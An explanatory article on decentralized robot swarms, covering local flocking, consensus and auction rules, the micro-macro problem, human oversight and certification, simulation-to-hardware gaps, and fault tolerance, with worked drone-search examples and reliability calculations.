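# Decentralized control in robot swarms: human oversight and certification

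## What a decentralized robot swarm is

A decentralized robot swarm is a group of robots with no central controller, in which each robot acts on what it senses nearby and the messages it receives from nearby robots. Engineers took the idea from ants, bees and flocking birds, which coordinate without a leader. They hoped to build groups that keep working as robots are added or lost. Without a central controller, there is no single place from which a person can see, steer or check the whole group, which creates unusual problems for the people who supervise swarms and the authorities who approve them.

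Suppose a mountain rescue team sends twenty drones to search a square kilometre of moorland for a missing walker. A laptop runs a central dispatcher, a single program that receives all the robots' reports and assigns their tasks. The program divides the moor into strips, assigns one to each drone, and receives positions, battery levels and camera detections in return. Each drone has its own strip and readings but no information about the other nineteen. If a drone crashes, its reports stop and the dispatcher assigns the unfinished strip to another. If a drone only loses its radio link, it follows a stored instruction, such as to climb and fly home. A laptop failure is more serious because all twenty drones lose their source of tasks at once.

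A decentralized swarm can do the same search without a dispatcher. The team loads one program onto every drone, marks the boundary of the search area and launches. Each drone broadcasts its position and a record of the ground it has covered, over a radio that reaches perhaps 200 metres. It keeps a minimum distance from any drone whose broadcasts it receives, heads for the nearest ground that neither it nor its neighbors have covered, and circles when its thermal camera detects a warm body. Each of these behaviors follows a local rule, an instruction for how one robot should act on its own sensing and its neighbors' messages. A drone at the southern edge has no information about the northern edge beyond what its neighbors pass along. If a drone crashes, the drones around it stop receiving its broadcasts and move into the gap, though they will search again whatever it covered after its last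 broadcast. If the links between two halves of the group fail, both halves keep searching, but each half's record of what the other has covered grows increasingly out of date. If the team still has a laptop open, it shows only what the nearest drones relay.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the gap between radio range and search area is realistic. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes small boats whose links reached up to 40 metres while the boats could be more than 200 metres apart. The researchers removed boats during a monitoring task to test whether the rest could cope. They also ran the same clustering and dispersion controllers on groups of four to eight boats, and performance was similar at each size. These results come from tests in open water, but with a very small swarm.

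### Central, decentralized and hybrid control

In decentralized control, each robot decides from local information and no central unit directs the group. The robots can still communicate with people. Under the criteria Şahin (2005) proposed in *Swarm Robotics*, a channel reaching every robot may be used to load a common program, but not to coordinate the robots afterwards. A rescue team could therefore upload a common program to twenty drones, and the group could still count as a swarm. Şahin thought most researchers would accept groups of 10 to 20 as swarms, as long as the method could in principle scale up. He meant his criteria to measure how far the term "swarm robotics" applies, and warned against using them as a checklist.

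The operator (the person who commands or supervises the swarm) still defines the mission. Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone swarms*, describes this as defining the "what" and not the "how". The operator specifies what to search for and a few global settings, such as the area and a preferred speed, and the drones negotiate their flight plans in real time. They often communicate by broadcast alone, which keeps delays short but gives the sender no acknowledgement. A drone on the moor would have to infer from its neighbors' movements and messages whether they had received its record of covered ground.

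The twenty drones may end up spread evenly over the moor even though none of their programs specifies an even spread. This is emergent behavior, which is group behavior that results from many local interactions. It can also be harmful, as when two drones keep giving way to each other at the mouth of a gully and neither ever searches it. An engineer wants a particular behavior from the group but can program only the individual robots. Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2020), in *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics*, call this the micro-macro problem and consider it probably the hardest part of the subject. They also list, among the lessons of the field's first two decades, that fault tolerance and scalability do not come automatically with a swarm and need careful design.

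A hybrid architecture combines local decisions with some central or hierarchical command. On the moor, the laptop might give each group of five drones a quarter of the area and leave the five to share it out by local rules. Vásárhelyi expects hybrids to work best in most practical systems. He would decentralize only where there is a clear benefit, as in last-minute collision avoidance, and keep everything else as central and deterministic as possible. Dorigo and colleagues start from self-organization instead. They concede that some hierarchy could make a swarm easier to design and control, but it would also introduce a single point of failure and make the swarm harder to scale. They point to 2017 work by Mathews and colleagues, whose robots can form a hierarchy while operating and later dissolve it. How to decide when a swarm should switch was still an open question.

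Whether a robot swarm is decentralized depends on where the choice of each robot's next action comes from, not on how many robots there are. The term "decentralized swarm" is most often misapplied to drone light shows. In the usual design, a ground station works out every trajectory and each drone follows its own, so the drones need not communicate with one another. Some show drones could probably finish their routine with the ground station switched off, because the flight path is stored on board, but they would still be following a central plan. A delivery fleet of any size is also centralized if one server takes the orders, picks the aircraft and sets the routes.

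The distinction between central and decentralized control matters for reading the evidence, because the most impressive numbers tend to come from central control. According to Vásárhelyi, the largest real-world swarms, in drone shows and military operations, are centrally controlled, and central systems can already run several thousand drones. His own research group's decentralized flocking and traffic experiments used 50 to 100 real quadcopters outdoors; the accompanying figure of 5,000 is from simulation. His team at first believed that decentralization was the only future for drone swarms and founded a company in 2015, but demand for large decentralized swarms never really arrived. The company moved into light shows, so he now has a commercial stake in central control, though his account carries some weight because he started out favoring decentralization. Official documents seldom distinguish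 between the two. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), about a trial with Australian and American troops, explains drone swarms as "large groups of drones working together", which fits both versions of the moorland search.

### Where the field came from

The first widely known demonstration of group motion from local rules was a computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) wanted to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three behaviors in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Many viewers immediately recognized the result as a flock. Reynolds noted that a real flock strongly appears to be centrally controlled, although all the evidence suggests that each animal acts only on its own local perception. He also had trouble directing his simulated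 flocks, a problem that operators of robot swarms share. He liked their unplanned behavior except when a deadline was near, and he reported spending a lot of time trying to get them to go where he wanted.

Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989 in their work on "cellular robotic systems", which were collections of simple, self-organizing robots, simulated at that stage. Martinoli also credits Suzanne Hackwood in *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*. Researchers studying insect societies and designers of optimization algorithms soon adopted the term, and by 1999 a standard book on the subject was using it for any algorithm or problem-solving device inspired by social insects. The work that still involved physical machines came to be called "swarm robotics". Şahin defined this as the study of how to design many relatively simple robots so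 that a desired collective behavior emerges from their local interactions with each other and with their surroundings. He offered the definition partly to keep the new term from broadening in the same way. Beni also wrote in *From Swarm Intelligence to Swarm Robotics* that the terminology had become somewhat confusing as the various areas of "swarm" research grew.

Robot experiments in the 1990s tested stigmergy, a form of indirect coordination in which the trace one agent leaves in the environment prompts the next agent's work, as with an ant's scent trail. The European Swarm-bots project (2001–2005) built up to 20 robots that could physically link to cross rough ground or pull objects. In the following decade, the Kilobot, a small, very simple robot, made experiments with a thousand machines possible. But in 2020 Dorigo and colleagues wrote that no real-world application of swarm robotics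 existed. *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (2024) still found no commercial applications, and in July 2026 Vásárhelyi described the market as missing. Most evidence about supervising decentralized swarms therefore comes from laboratories, simulations and field trials rather than daily operation.

### Oversight, verification and certification

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, direct, interrupt and answer for what the swarm does. On the moor, the search leader can tell which ground the drones have covered, send them to a ravine where someone heard a shout, bring them all down when a helicopter approaches, and explain afterwards why they missed a corner. With a dispatcher, all of this goes through one program that logs its decisions. Vásárhelyi considers this one of the main advantages of central control, because responsibility is clear and the cause of a failure is easier to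 trace. With local rules, the leader has to get a message to drones that may be out of range, then wait for its effect to spread. Dorigo and colleagues point out that a self-organized swarm has no clear entity with which a person could communicate.

Understanding is the part of oversight that psychologists have studied longest, under the name of situational awareness. The usual account comes from Endsley (1995), in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems*, and has three levels:

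- Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a situation. The search leader sees eighteen drone symbols on the screen where there should be twenty.
- Comprehension is working out what those elements mean together. The leader realizes that the missing two flew behind a ridge and have probably lost radio contact, not crashed.
- Projection is anticipating what comes next. The leader foresees that the ground behind the ridge will still be unsearched when the batteries run low.

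Each level depends on the ones below it, so a failure at the lowest level undermines all the others. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, which extends the model to people who supervise autonomous vehicles from a distance, notes that in ordinary driving, failure to look is the cause of accidents cited most often in insurance documents. The two versions of the search differ most in projection. With a dispatcher, the leader can read the next ten minutes off the task list, but under local rules there is no list, so the leader has to predict how interactions will turn out.

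Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* sets out three elements on which most definitions agree: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. Suppose the leader studied the coverage map every minute at the start, saw nothing wrong for an hour, and is now busy on the radio with the ground party. One drone's lens has fogged over, but the drone keeps marking ground as searched. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as the radio does here.

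Verification means showing by proof, simulation or test that a system meets a stated requirement. For the rescue drones, a requirement might be that no two ever come within five metres, or that they cover the whole moor in forty minutes. If a dispatcher plans the paths, an engineer can check them against each other before takeoff. With local rules there are no planned paths to check, so the engineer has to show that the rules keep the drones apart whatever their starting arrangement and whichever messages are lost. Vásárhelyi thinks formal guarantees of safety and regulatory compliance are significantly harder to give with local rules. This is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but it follows fairly directly from the micro-macro problem.

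Certification is a formal finding by an authority or authorized body that a system meets set requirements. For example, an aviation authority might examine the rescue team's drone model and find its airframe, battery and return-home function acceptable. Verification supplies evidence for such a finding. An engineer who runs ten thousand simulated searches may have verified something about the system, but this does not certify it.

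People easily confuse certifying a machine with approving an operation. The drone model's certificate covers every drone built to that design, within the limits it states. An operational approval lets a particular organization fly particular aircraft in a particular place under stated conditions. For example, it might let this team fly these twenty drones over this moor, below a certain height, with a trained person able to end the flight. Permission for one pilot to fly several drones at once is an operational approval. Neither process necessarily establishes how a swarm will behave. Certifying the drone model does not certify a swarm of twenty, because spacing and coverage are properties of the group and are not in any single drone's specification. An operational approval could require a fence around the area and a speed limit without anyone having established what the drones will do inside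 the fence.

Much of ordinary oversight and certification relies on a plan that a person can review beforehand, compare with events and hold someone to later. The plan may be in a flight schedule, a dispatcher's task list or a pilot's head. When no component of a swarm holds the whole plan, what can a person still oversee, and what can an authority certify?

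## How local rules produce group behavior

Engineers write only the local rule for a decentralized swarm, so it is the only part of the swarm's behavior that anyone can read before launch. Most local rules run as a short cycle of sensing, computing and acting, which a robot often repeats within a second. Flocking rules keep robots moving together, consensus rules bring them to a common value, and task-allocation rules divide work among them.

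### Flocking

Most flocking rules build on the three behaviors that Reynolds gave his boids, and many combine them as a weighted sum of vectors. A vector here is an arrow with a direction and a length. From the positions and velocities of its neighbors, each robot computes three arrows:

- Separation points away from the neighbors, and it grows longer as they get closer.
- Alignment is the neighbors' average velocity minus the robot's own velocity, which is the form that *Sensor Object Plausibilization with Boids Flocking Algorithm* (2022) uses.
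- Cohesion points toward the neighbors' average position.

The robot multiplies each arrow by a weight and adds the results to get the change in its velocity.

Suppose one of the rescue drones is flying due east at 4 metres per second. One neighbor is 10 metres to the north, moving at 4 metres per second east and 2 north. Another is 20 metres to the east, moving at 4 metres per second east and 4 north. For separation, each neighbor contributes an arrow pointing away from it, with a length of 1 divided by its distance. The weights below are invented.

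| Term | East | North | Weight | Weighted east | Weighted north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | −0.05 | −0.10 | 10 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Alignment | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Cohesion | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Change in velocity | | | | 0 | 0.75 |

The drone's new velocity is 4 east and 0.75 north, so it turns about 11 degrees to the north, toward the nearer neighbor. If that neighbor were only 5 metres away, the north-south part of the separation term would double and the drone would turn about 5 degrees south instead. The turn changes direction when the neighbor is about 6 metres away. That distance is not written in the program but follows from the three weights and what the neighbors are doing, so an engineer cannot confirm a minimum spacing just by reading the rule. Reynolds ranked collision avoidance above the other behaviors, whereas in a plain weighted sum a strong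 enough alignment term can cancel separation.

Designers adapt the rules to suit the hardware. *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020) omits alignment, uses the relative positions of nearby drones, and adds a migration term that points toward a goal. Its experiments used weights of 7 for separation and 1 each for cohesion and migration, with a speed limit of half a metre per second. The terms measure different things, so the weight of 7 does not mean that separation mattered seven times as much.

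*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes drones that follow a rule taken from studies of schooling fish. Each drone calculates how strongly every other drone would change its motion, then responds only to the two with the most influence. For each of those two, it calculates an alignment turn, which depends on the difference in heading, and an attraction turn, which depends on the neighbor's direction and distance. Two numbers, the alignment gain and the attraction gain, set the strength of these turns. Below a preferred distance, the attraction becomes repulsion. This was the only collision avoidance between drones, and the researchers kept it simple so that it would not disturb the behavior they wanted to study.

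### Consensus

Alignment is one case of a more general rule for reaching agreement. Suppose the rescue drones have to settle on a common altitude, and each can exchange messages only with the drones in range. Under the consensus rule, each robot keeps moving its own value toward its neighbors' values:

dxᵢ/dt = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over every neighbor j of robot i

Here xᵢ is robot i's value, in this case its altitude, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it changes. A drone at 40 metres with neighbors at 45 and 60 adds the differences, 5 and 20, and climbs at 25 metres per unit of time. The designer sets the length of that unit by choosing how strongly the robots respond.

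The drones end up at the average of their starting altitudes as long as the network is undirected and connected. In such a network, every link works both ways, and a message can get from any drone to any other, through intermediaries if necessary. *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) credits the proof to Olfati-Saber and Murray. Each link moves the lower drone up and the higher drone down at the same rate, so the average altitude stays constant. The total disagreement keeps shrinking as long as any two linked drones differ in altitude. In a connected network, it can stop shrinking only when all the drones are level, and since the average hasn't changed, they must be level at the starting average.

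If the network splits in two, each group of drones settles on its own average altitude. If one drone's receiver fails but its transmitter still works, it holds its starting altitude and becomes an unintended leader, because the others gradually move to that altitude even if it is unsuitable.

How quickly the drones agree depends on who is in range of whom. Engineers record this in a matrix, or grid of numbers, called the graph Laplacian. *Convergence Analysis for Regular Wireless Consensus Networks* (2014) defines it as the degree matrix minus the adjacency matrix. In other words, each diagonal entry counts a robot's neighbors, and every other entry is −1 if the two robots have a link and 0 if they do not. For four drones in a line, each in range only of the next, it looks like this:

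| | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Drone 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Drone 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If L is this matrix and x is the list of altitudes, the rule for the whole group is dx/dt = −Lx. Under this rule, certain patterns of altitudes shrink without changing shape, each at a rate given by its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and belongs to the pattern in which all the drones are at the same altitude, which does not change. The second-smallest, λ₂, is called the algebraic connectivity and belongs to the disagreement that takes longest to fade. It is greater than zero only if the network is connected. The survey *An Overview of Recent Progress in the Study of Distributed Multi-agent Coordination* (2012) gives λ₂ as the worst-case speed of convergence on a connected undirected network.

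When drones are linked in a line, the altitude differences that fade most slowly form a gradual slope from one end to the other. Suppose the four drones are 9.24 metres above their average altitude, 3.83 above, 3.83 below and 9.24 below. Drone 1 has one neighbor, 5.41 metres lower, so it descends at a rate of 5.41, or 0.59 times its distance from the average. Drone 2 has one neighbor 5.41 metres higher and one 7.66 metres lower, so it descends at a rate of 2.25, again 0.59 times its distance from the average. Drones 3 and 4 climb in the same proportion, so the slope keeps its shape as it flattens, and λ₂ is about 0.59.

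For n robots in a line, λ₂ = 2 − 2cos(π/n). This gives 0.59 for four robots and 0.098 for ten, so the slowest disagreement halves in about 1.2 units of time with four robots and 7.1 with ten. The longer line is slower because influence from one end has to pass through every robot in between to reach the other. When ten robots are all in range of one another, λ₂ is 10, about a hundred times its value for the line. A search leader could therefore see drones running the same program agree almost at once when they are bunched together at launch, but much more slowly when they have spread out along a valley. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a tutorial, also links a higher λ₂ to greater resilience against failures.

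Real robots update in steps, so they can also fail to agree because the step size is too large. At each step a robot adds up the differences between its neighbors' values and its own, multiplies the total by the step size and adds the result to its own value. Suppose two robots hold the values 0 and 10. With a step size of 0.25 they move to 2.5 and 7.5 and soon agree. With a step size of 1 they swap values at every step and never agree, and with a larger step size the gap between them grows.

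Late messages can also prevent agreement. According to *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks*, the longest delay a network can tolerate increases as the largest eigenvalue of its Laplacian decreases. Adding a link never lowers any of the eigenvalues, so the extra links that speed up agreement can also make the swarm less tolerant of slow radios.

### Sharing out tasks

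Robots that have agreed on a number still have to decide which of them does what. Suppose the thermal cameras have picked up several warm spots on the moor, and a drone has to go down and look at each. One approach, borrowed from models of insect colonies, uses response thresholds. Each robot senses a stimulus that grows as the task becomes more urgent, and it tends to take the task when the stimulus is large compared with its own threshold. In a common version, the probability of responding is s²/(s² + θ²), where s is the stimulus and θ is the threshold.

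Suppose the stimulus is the number of minutes a warm spot has gone unchecked. After 10 minutes, a drone with a threshold of 5 responds with a probability of 80%, and a drone with a threshold of 20 responds with a probability of 20%. If the two decide once, independently, there is a 68% chance that exactly one goes, a 16% chance that both go and a 16% chance that neither does. If neither goes, the stimulus keeps growing, and by 40 minutes their probabilities are 98% and 80%. Once a drone has checked the spot, the stimulus drops to zero and the others continue searching. The drones can do this without negotiating, as long as they share a measure of how long the spot has gone unchecked. But nobody can tell the search leader beforehand which drone will go.

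An auction assigns tasks to robots explicitly. The best-known decentralized version is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced it along with a simpler version for one task per robot. CBBA alternates between two phases. In the first, each robot builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks, by repeatedly adding the task that raises its own score the most. In the second, the robots exchange bids with their neighbors, and the highest bid for each task wins. A robot that loses a task drops it and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the lost task.

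In a small example, drone A starts at the 0-metre mark of a straight track and drone B at the 1,000-metre mark, with warm spots at 200, 600 and 900 metres. A spot is worth 10 points, minus one for every 100 metres the drone flies before reaching it. Drone A plans to visit all three in order and bids 8, 4 and 1. Drone B plans to visit them in reverse order and bids 9 for the spot at 900 metres, 6 for the one at 600 and 2 for the one at 200. When they exchange bids, A keeps the spot at 200 metres and B wins the other two. If A and B are out of range of each other, a drone between them can pass the bids along.

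Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, the robots converge on an assignment with no conflicts, even when they start with inconsistent information. They also proved a limit on how poor the final assignment can be. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still describes CBBA as a widely adopted baseline, but criticizes it for treating tasks as independent. In the paper's method, robots bid on groups of tasks that lie close together.

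Proofs of this kind depend on messages getting through. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested an asynchronous version of CBBA, in which robots do not have to update in step, and other allocation methods. In one part of the study, four simulated robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before moving. An assignment counted as stable once every target was on exactly one robot's list and the lists then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The CBBA variant reached a stable assignment in 98 of 100 trials with perfect communication, but in only 9 when the simulator dropped half the messages at random. In 35 of the trials with dropped messages, the robots reached a complete, conflict-free assignment at some point but usually did not keep it.

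Two of the other methods succeeded in all 100 trials under the same message losses, but the test favored at least one of them, in which every robot computes the full assignment for itself from shared information. All the robots in the test began with identical information, and the method sent no messages of its own, so message loss could not affect it. On the moor, drones that had seen different warm spots would compute different assignments.

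The practical damage was smaller than one might expect from the 9 in 100 figure. Lott and Honary also simulated whole missions in which the robots kept reallocating targets as they moved. Across 24 kinds and degrees of poor communication, the robot with the most work traveled 26.9 steps on average under the CBBA variant, compared with 24.5 under the best method. Robots that missed a message sometimes went to a target that another had already visited. When the aim was to minimize total travel, these repeat visits happened 1.2 times per ten-target mission with one method and 3.4 times with another. The simulations used a grid without obstacles and exempted the messages that prevented collisions from loss, so they show how poor communication affects efficiency, not safety. Lost messages also create a problem for supervisors, because the robots' lists of who is doing what can then disagree, and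 those lists are the closest thing a swarm has to a readable plan.

### From a wanted behavior to a rule

Because of the micro-macro problem, designers cannot simply calculate a rule from the group behavior they want. They propose a rule, watch what the group does and revise it.

The oldest way to produce group behavior is to write each robot's rule by hand, and the rule can be very short. In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used small wheeled robots whose only sensor was a camera that detected whether another robot's green ball was in view. If each robot drives forward, turning left when it sees green and right when it does not, the group can form a rotating circle, a pattern called milling. If each robot reverses when it sees green and otherwise turns on the spot, the group can spread out evenly. Neither rule includes a circle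 or a spacing, and each pattern appears only for some combinations of speed, turning rate, sensor range and number of robots.

To find those combinations, the researchers first measured how fast the robots actually moved and how far away their cameras could detect a ball. They put those measurements, including the differences between individual robots, into a simple simulator, ran it over many settings, and mapped which pattern each setting produced. They then tried the promising settings on the real robots and got both behaviors within the first few attempts, with six robots milling and eight spreading out. One faulty robot kept missing the robot in front of it and drifting inward, which led them to try a group in which one member follows a different rule. That group formed a stable "bull's-eye" pattern they had not been looking for, with one robot in the middle of the circle.

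A computer can also revise the rule automatically. In an evolutionary search, the designer defines a score for the group's behavior and expresses the rule as a list of numbers, such as the three flocking weights or the connections in a small neural network. The computer simulates a swarm for each of many random lists, keeps the highest-scoring lists, makes slightly altered copies and repeats this for many generations. This kind of search produced the 2015 clustering and dispersion controllers for small boats. Some designers limit the search to combinations of handwritten behaviors. This makes the resulting rules less likely to depend on errors in the simulator, but it may rule out the best solution.

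The score has to capture everything the designer cares about. If it rewards only distance between drones, the search will probably produce a group that scatters. *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (2018), which compares a learned controller that uses vision with one that uses positions, measures the smallest distance between any two drones to detect collisions, the largest distance to detect a flock that has spread too far or split, and how well the drones are aligned.

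In multi-agent reinforcement learning, simulated robots improve by trial and error. After each action, or at the end of a run, a robot receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's rule to make higher rewards more likely. Learning in a group is harder because a reward for the group's performance does not show which robot's action helped, and because each robot's teammates are also learning and keep changing their behavior. A common remedy is to let the learning algorithm use every robot's position and action during training, but to give the finished rule only what one robot can sense, so that the swarm is still decentralized in operation.

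A person can inspect a handwritten rule with three weights and test what happens when one of them changes. A trained neural network may contain thousands of numbers, none with an obvious meaning, which makes it harder to find which part of the rule caused a fault. This difference matters less for predicting the swarm, because even the three-weight rule does not show how the group will behave.

### From simulation to hardware

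All these methods depend on simulation because large experiments with real robots are slow and expensive. The evidence is mixed on how well simulated results transfer to real robots. Vega and colleagues compared nine physical trials of milling with their simulator's map, and the pattern matched in five. They had built a deliberately rough simulator to suggest which experiments to try first. It served that purpose, but it would be poor evidence that a particular setting was safe.

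Verdoucq and colleagues flew ten drones outdoors, raising the alignment gain step by step, and compared the results with a simulator fitted to recorded flights. In both, the drones went from a loose group with little common direction, which the researchers call swarming, to all flying the same way, which they call schooling. The change came at lower gains in simulation (between 0.05 and 0.075) than in flight (between 0.1 and 0.2). Simulated alignment was already at its maximum by 0.1, so an engineer who chose that gain expecting strong alignment would have launched the swarm at the edge of the transition. The researchers think the difference most likely came from their simplified model of how a drone responds to commands. They attribute the extra noise in the flight data to wind, delays and transmission errors.

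The flights were also less decentralized than the rule. Each drone had its own controller, but for technical reasons the drones received commands through a ground control center, which supplied positions once a second and received new target positions twice a second. The experiment is good evidence of how the rule affects real aircraft in wind, but weaker evidence about drones that have only their own radios and sensors.

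Researchers' choice of what to measure can also hide a gap. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) describes tests of a flocking algorithm on small quadcopters in simulation and in real flight. The published results cover only steady flight, because the researchers removed data from takeoff, landing and moving into position to keep errors from those phases out of the measurements. This is reasonable for judging the algorithm, but a safety assessor would also want the data from those phases.

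### Sudden changes of pattern

When robots follow local rules, each robot's change alters what its neighbors respond to. As a setting changes gradually, the group's pattern may therefore hardly change for a while and then change completely, whereas a slightly wrong number in a central plan usually gives a slightly wrong result.

Vega and colleagues' map for milling shows several such boundaries. They varied the robots' speed and turning rate but not the rule. Some combinations produced a circle and others an ellipse. Outside those regions, the robots collided in clusters or split into separate groups. Adding more robots would not necessarily have helped. Splitting has also occurred in the air. Verdoucq and colleagues describe 2011 work by Hauert and colleagues in which flocks of fixed-wing drones abruptly lost coherence if their communication range and maximum turning rate were not tuned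 together.

Verdoucq and colleagues used a measure called polarization to locate the boundary between swarming and schooling. Each drone's heading is treated as an arrow of length 1, and polarization is the length of the average arrow. If all the drones fly the same way, polarization is 1. For ten drones flying in random directions, it is around 0.28, because the headings in a small group don't cancel out perfectly. Near the boundary, polarization swings up and down even when nobody changes the settings. Physicists see the same thing in a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, and they call such a state critical. Large swings also mean that a small disturbance has a large effect.

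When the researchers raised the alignment gain from 0.075 to 0.4 in flight, the drones lined up within about 5 seconds. When they lowered it again, the group took about 15 seconds to loosen. Loosening probably took longer because a high gain actively forces drones into line, while a low gain only stops doing so and leaves small disturbances to break up the formation. An operator making such a change would have to allow for the delay.

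Operators may have reasons to fly a swarm near the boundary on purpose. In simulation, a group in the critical region opened gaps to let an intruder drone through and recovered faster than a schooling group did. In the outdoor flights, the swarm recovered within about 5 or 6 seconds. However, the researchers acknowledge that the sensitivity behind this response also makes the swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings. For a rescue team that has to fly a swarm near a helicopter, predictable behavior may matter more than a quick escape.

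The boundary also shifts with group size. In simulation, going from ten drones to twenty doubled the alignment gain at which polarization fluctuated most. A gain of 0.1, which kept ten simulated drones well aligned, would put twenty close to the transition. Doubling a swarm could therefore disrupt an orderly flock even if its program stayed the same.

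## What decentralization does for scale and robustness

Decentralized control is meant to keep a swarm working as robots are added or lost. The swarm should have no single point of failure, each robot's communication load should stay the same as the swarm grows, and any robot should be able to take another's place. Each benefit depends on conditions that a particular swarm may not meet.

A decentralized search does not rely on a dispatcher, but the drones may still share other dependencies. Twenty drones running the same program have the same bugs, and if they all navigate by satellite, they all lose their positions when someone jams the signal. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes several units fail. The ground center in Verdoucq and colleagues' outdoor flights was another shared dependency.

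The wireless robots in *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2006) illustrate the communication benefit. Each robot broadcasts its own identity and those of its immediate neighbors, and no robot passes the message on. Only so many robots can fit within radio range, so the message is no longer in a group of 10,000 than in one of 100. A dispatcher that receives a report from every robot once a second would have to handle 100 times as many reports. However, each robot's load stays constant only if the robots don't crowd together and the task needs only local information. Under the consensus rule, the slowest-fading disagreement still takes about 100 times as long to halve in a line of 100 robots as in a line of ten.

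Robots can replace each other only if they are similar enough. If only four of the twenty rescue drones carry thermal cameras, losing those four ends the search for body heat even though sixteen drones are still flying. A replacement also needs enough battery to reach the lost drone's position and some record of what that drone had already done.

### A model of group reliability

Suppose that each of N robots works throughout a mission with probability p, independently of the others, and that the mission succeeds if at least k of them work. Reliability engineers call this a k-out-of-N system. Its probability of success is:

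P = Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i robots work. For example, a mission might need at least eight of ten robots, each of which works with probability 0.9. All ten work with probability 0.349, exactly nine with probability 0.387 and exactly eight with probability 0.194, so the mission succeeds with probability 0.93. If any one failure stalls the group, all ten must work, and the probability of success falls to 0.35.

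| Robots that must work | Success with 10 robots | Success with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| All | 0.35 | 0.00003 |

Adding robots therefore makes a group more reliable if it can tolerate enough failures, and less reliable otherwise. In a large group, the share of working robots settles close to 90%, so a mission that needs 80% is almost certain to succeed, while one that needs exactly 90% succeeds only slightly more than half the time. If the mission needed a fixed number of robots, such as eight, extra robots would always help.

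The assumption that drones fail independently matters just as much. If there is a 2% chance that a bug grounds every drone at once, no number of spares can raise the probability of success above 98%.

The formula also assumes that every robot is either working or gone. Suppose instead that one failure in ten stalls the whole group, so each robot has a 1% chance of causing a stall. The probability of avoiding a stall is then 0.90 for ten robots but only 0.37 for 100. A rare type of failure can therefore matter more in a large group than all the common ones.

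### Robots that partly fail

Winfield and Nembrini looked for failures of this kind in their wireless swarm, which was designed to gather around a beacon, much as marine robots might surround an oil spill. They listed six faults that a robot could have and reasoned through the effect of each on five group behaviors, assuming that the fault affected only one robot or a small share of the group:

- A robot with a failed radio loses touch with the group and wanders off. The group carries on, but there is now a stray robot in the area.
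- A robot with failed avoidance sensors may hit an obstacle or the beacon, but the other robots steer around it.
- A robot with a failed beacon sensor has almost no effect, because the rest of the group still moves toward the beacon.
- A robot with no power becomes an obstacle, and the others leave it behind.
- A robot with failed motors and a working radio stays in the network. Its neighbors still treat it as a member and try to keep in contact with it, so it can hold the whole group back like an anchor.
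- A robot with a failed control system will probably drive straight on and get lost, but at worst it stops and has the same effect as one with failed motors.

Of the 30 combinations of fault and behavior, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect. All six serious cases involved motors or control systems and arose when the group had to move. These counts are not probabilities, and the analysis left out design errors and radio noise. Still, the analysis shows why a completely dead robot can do less damage than a partly working one.

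Winfield and Nembrini also wrote a simple formula in which one motor failure defeats the swarm, but otherwise a single working robot can complete the mission. When each robot had a 10% chance of total failure and a 0.1% chance of motor failure, the most reliable swarm had only three or four robots. They warned that real swarms need more robots than that to produce their group behavior.

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect on ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Each robot could detect whether the beacon was in view but not its direction. Robots at the front blocked the view of those behind. Robots that could see the beacon stayed slightly farther from their neighbors than those in shadow, so the front robots kept moving away from those behind and the whole group drifted toward the beacon. This drift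 required at least five robots.

The researchers then disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them, which they called the self-repair time. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure | Mean self-repair time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if a failed robot did not slow the group | 328 |
| One robot completely dead | 387 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 |
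| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 |

A robot with dead motors kept sending out the infrared flashes that the others used to stay together. With two such robots, the group reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

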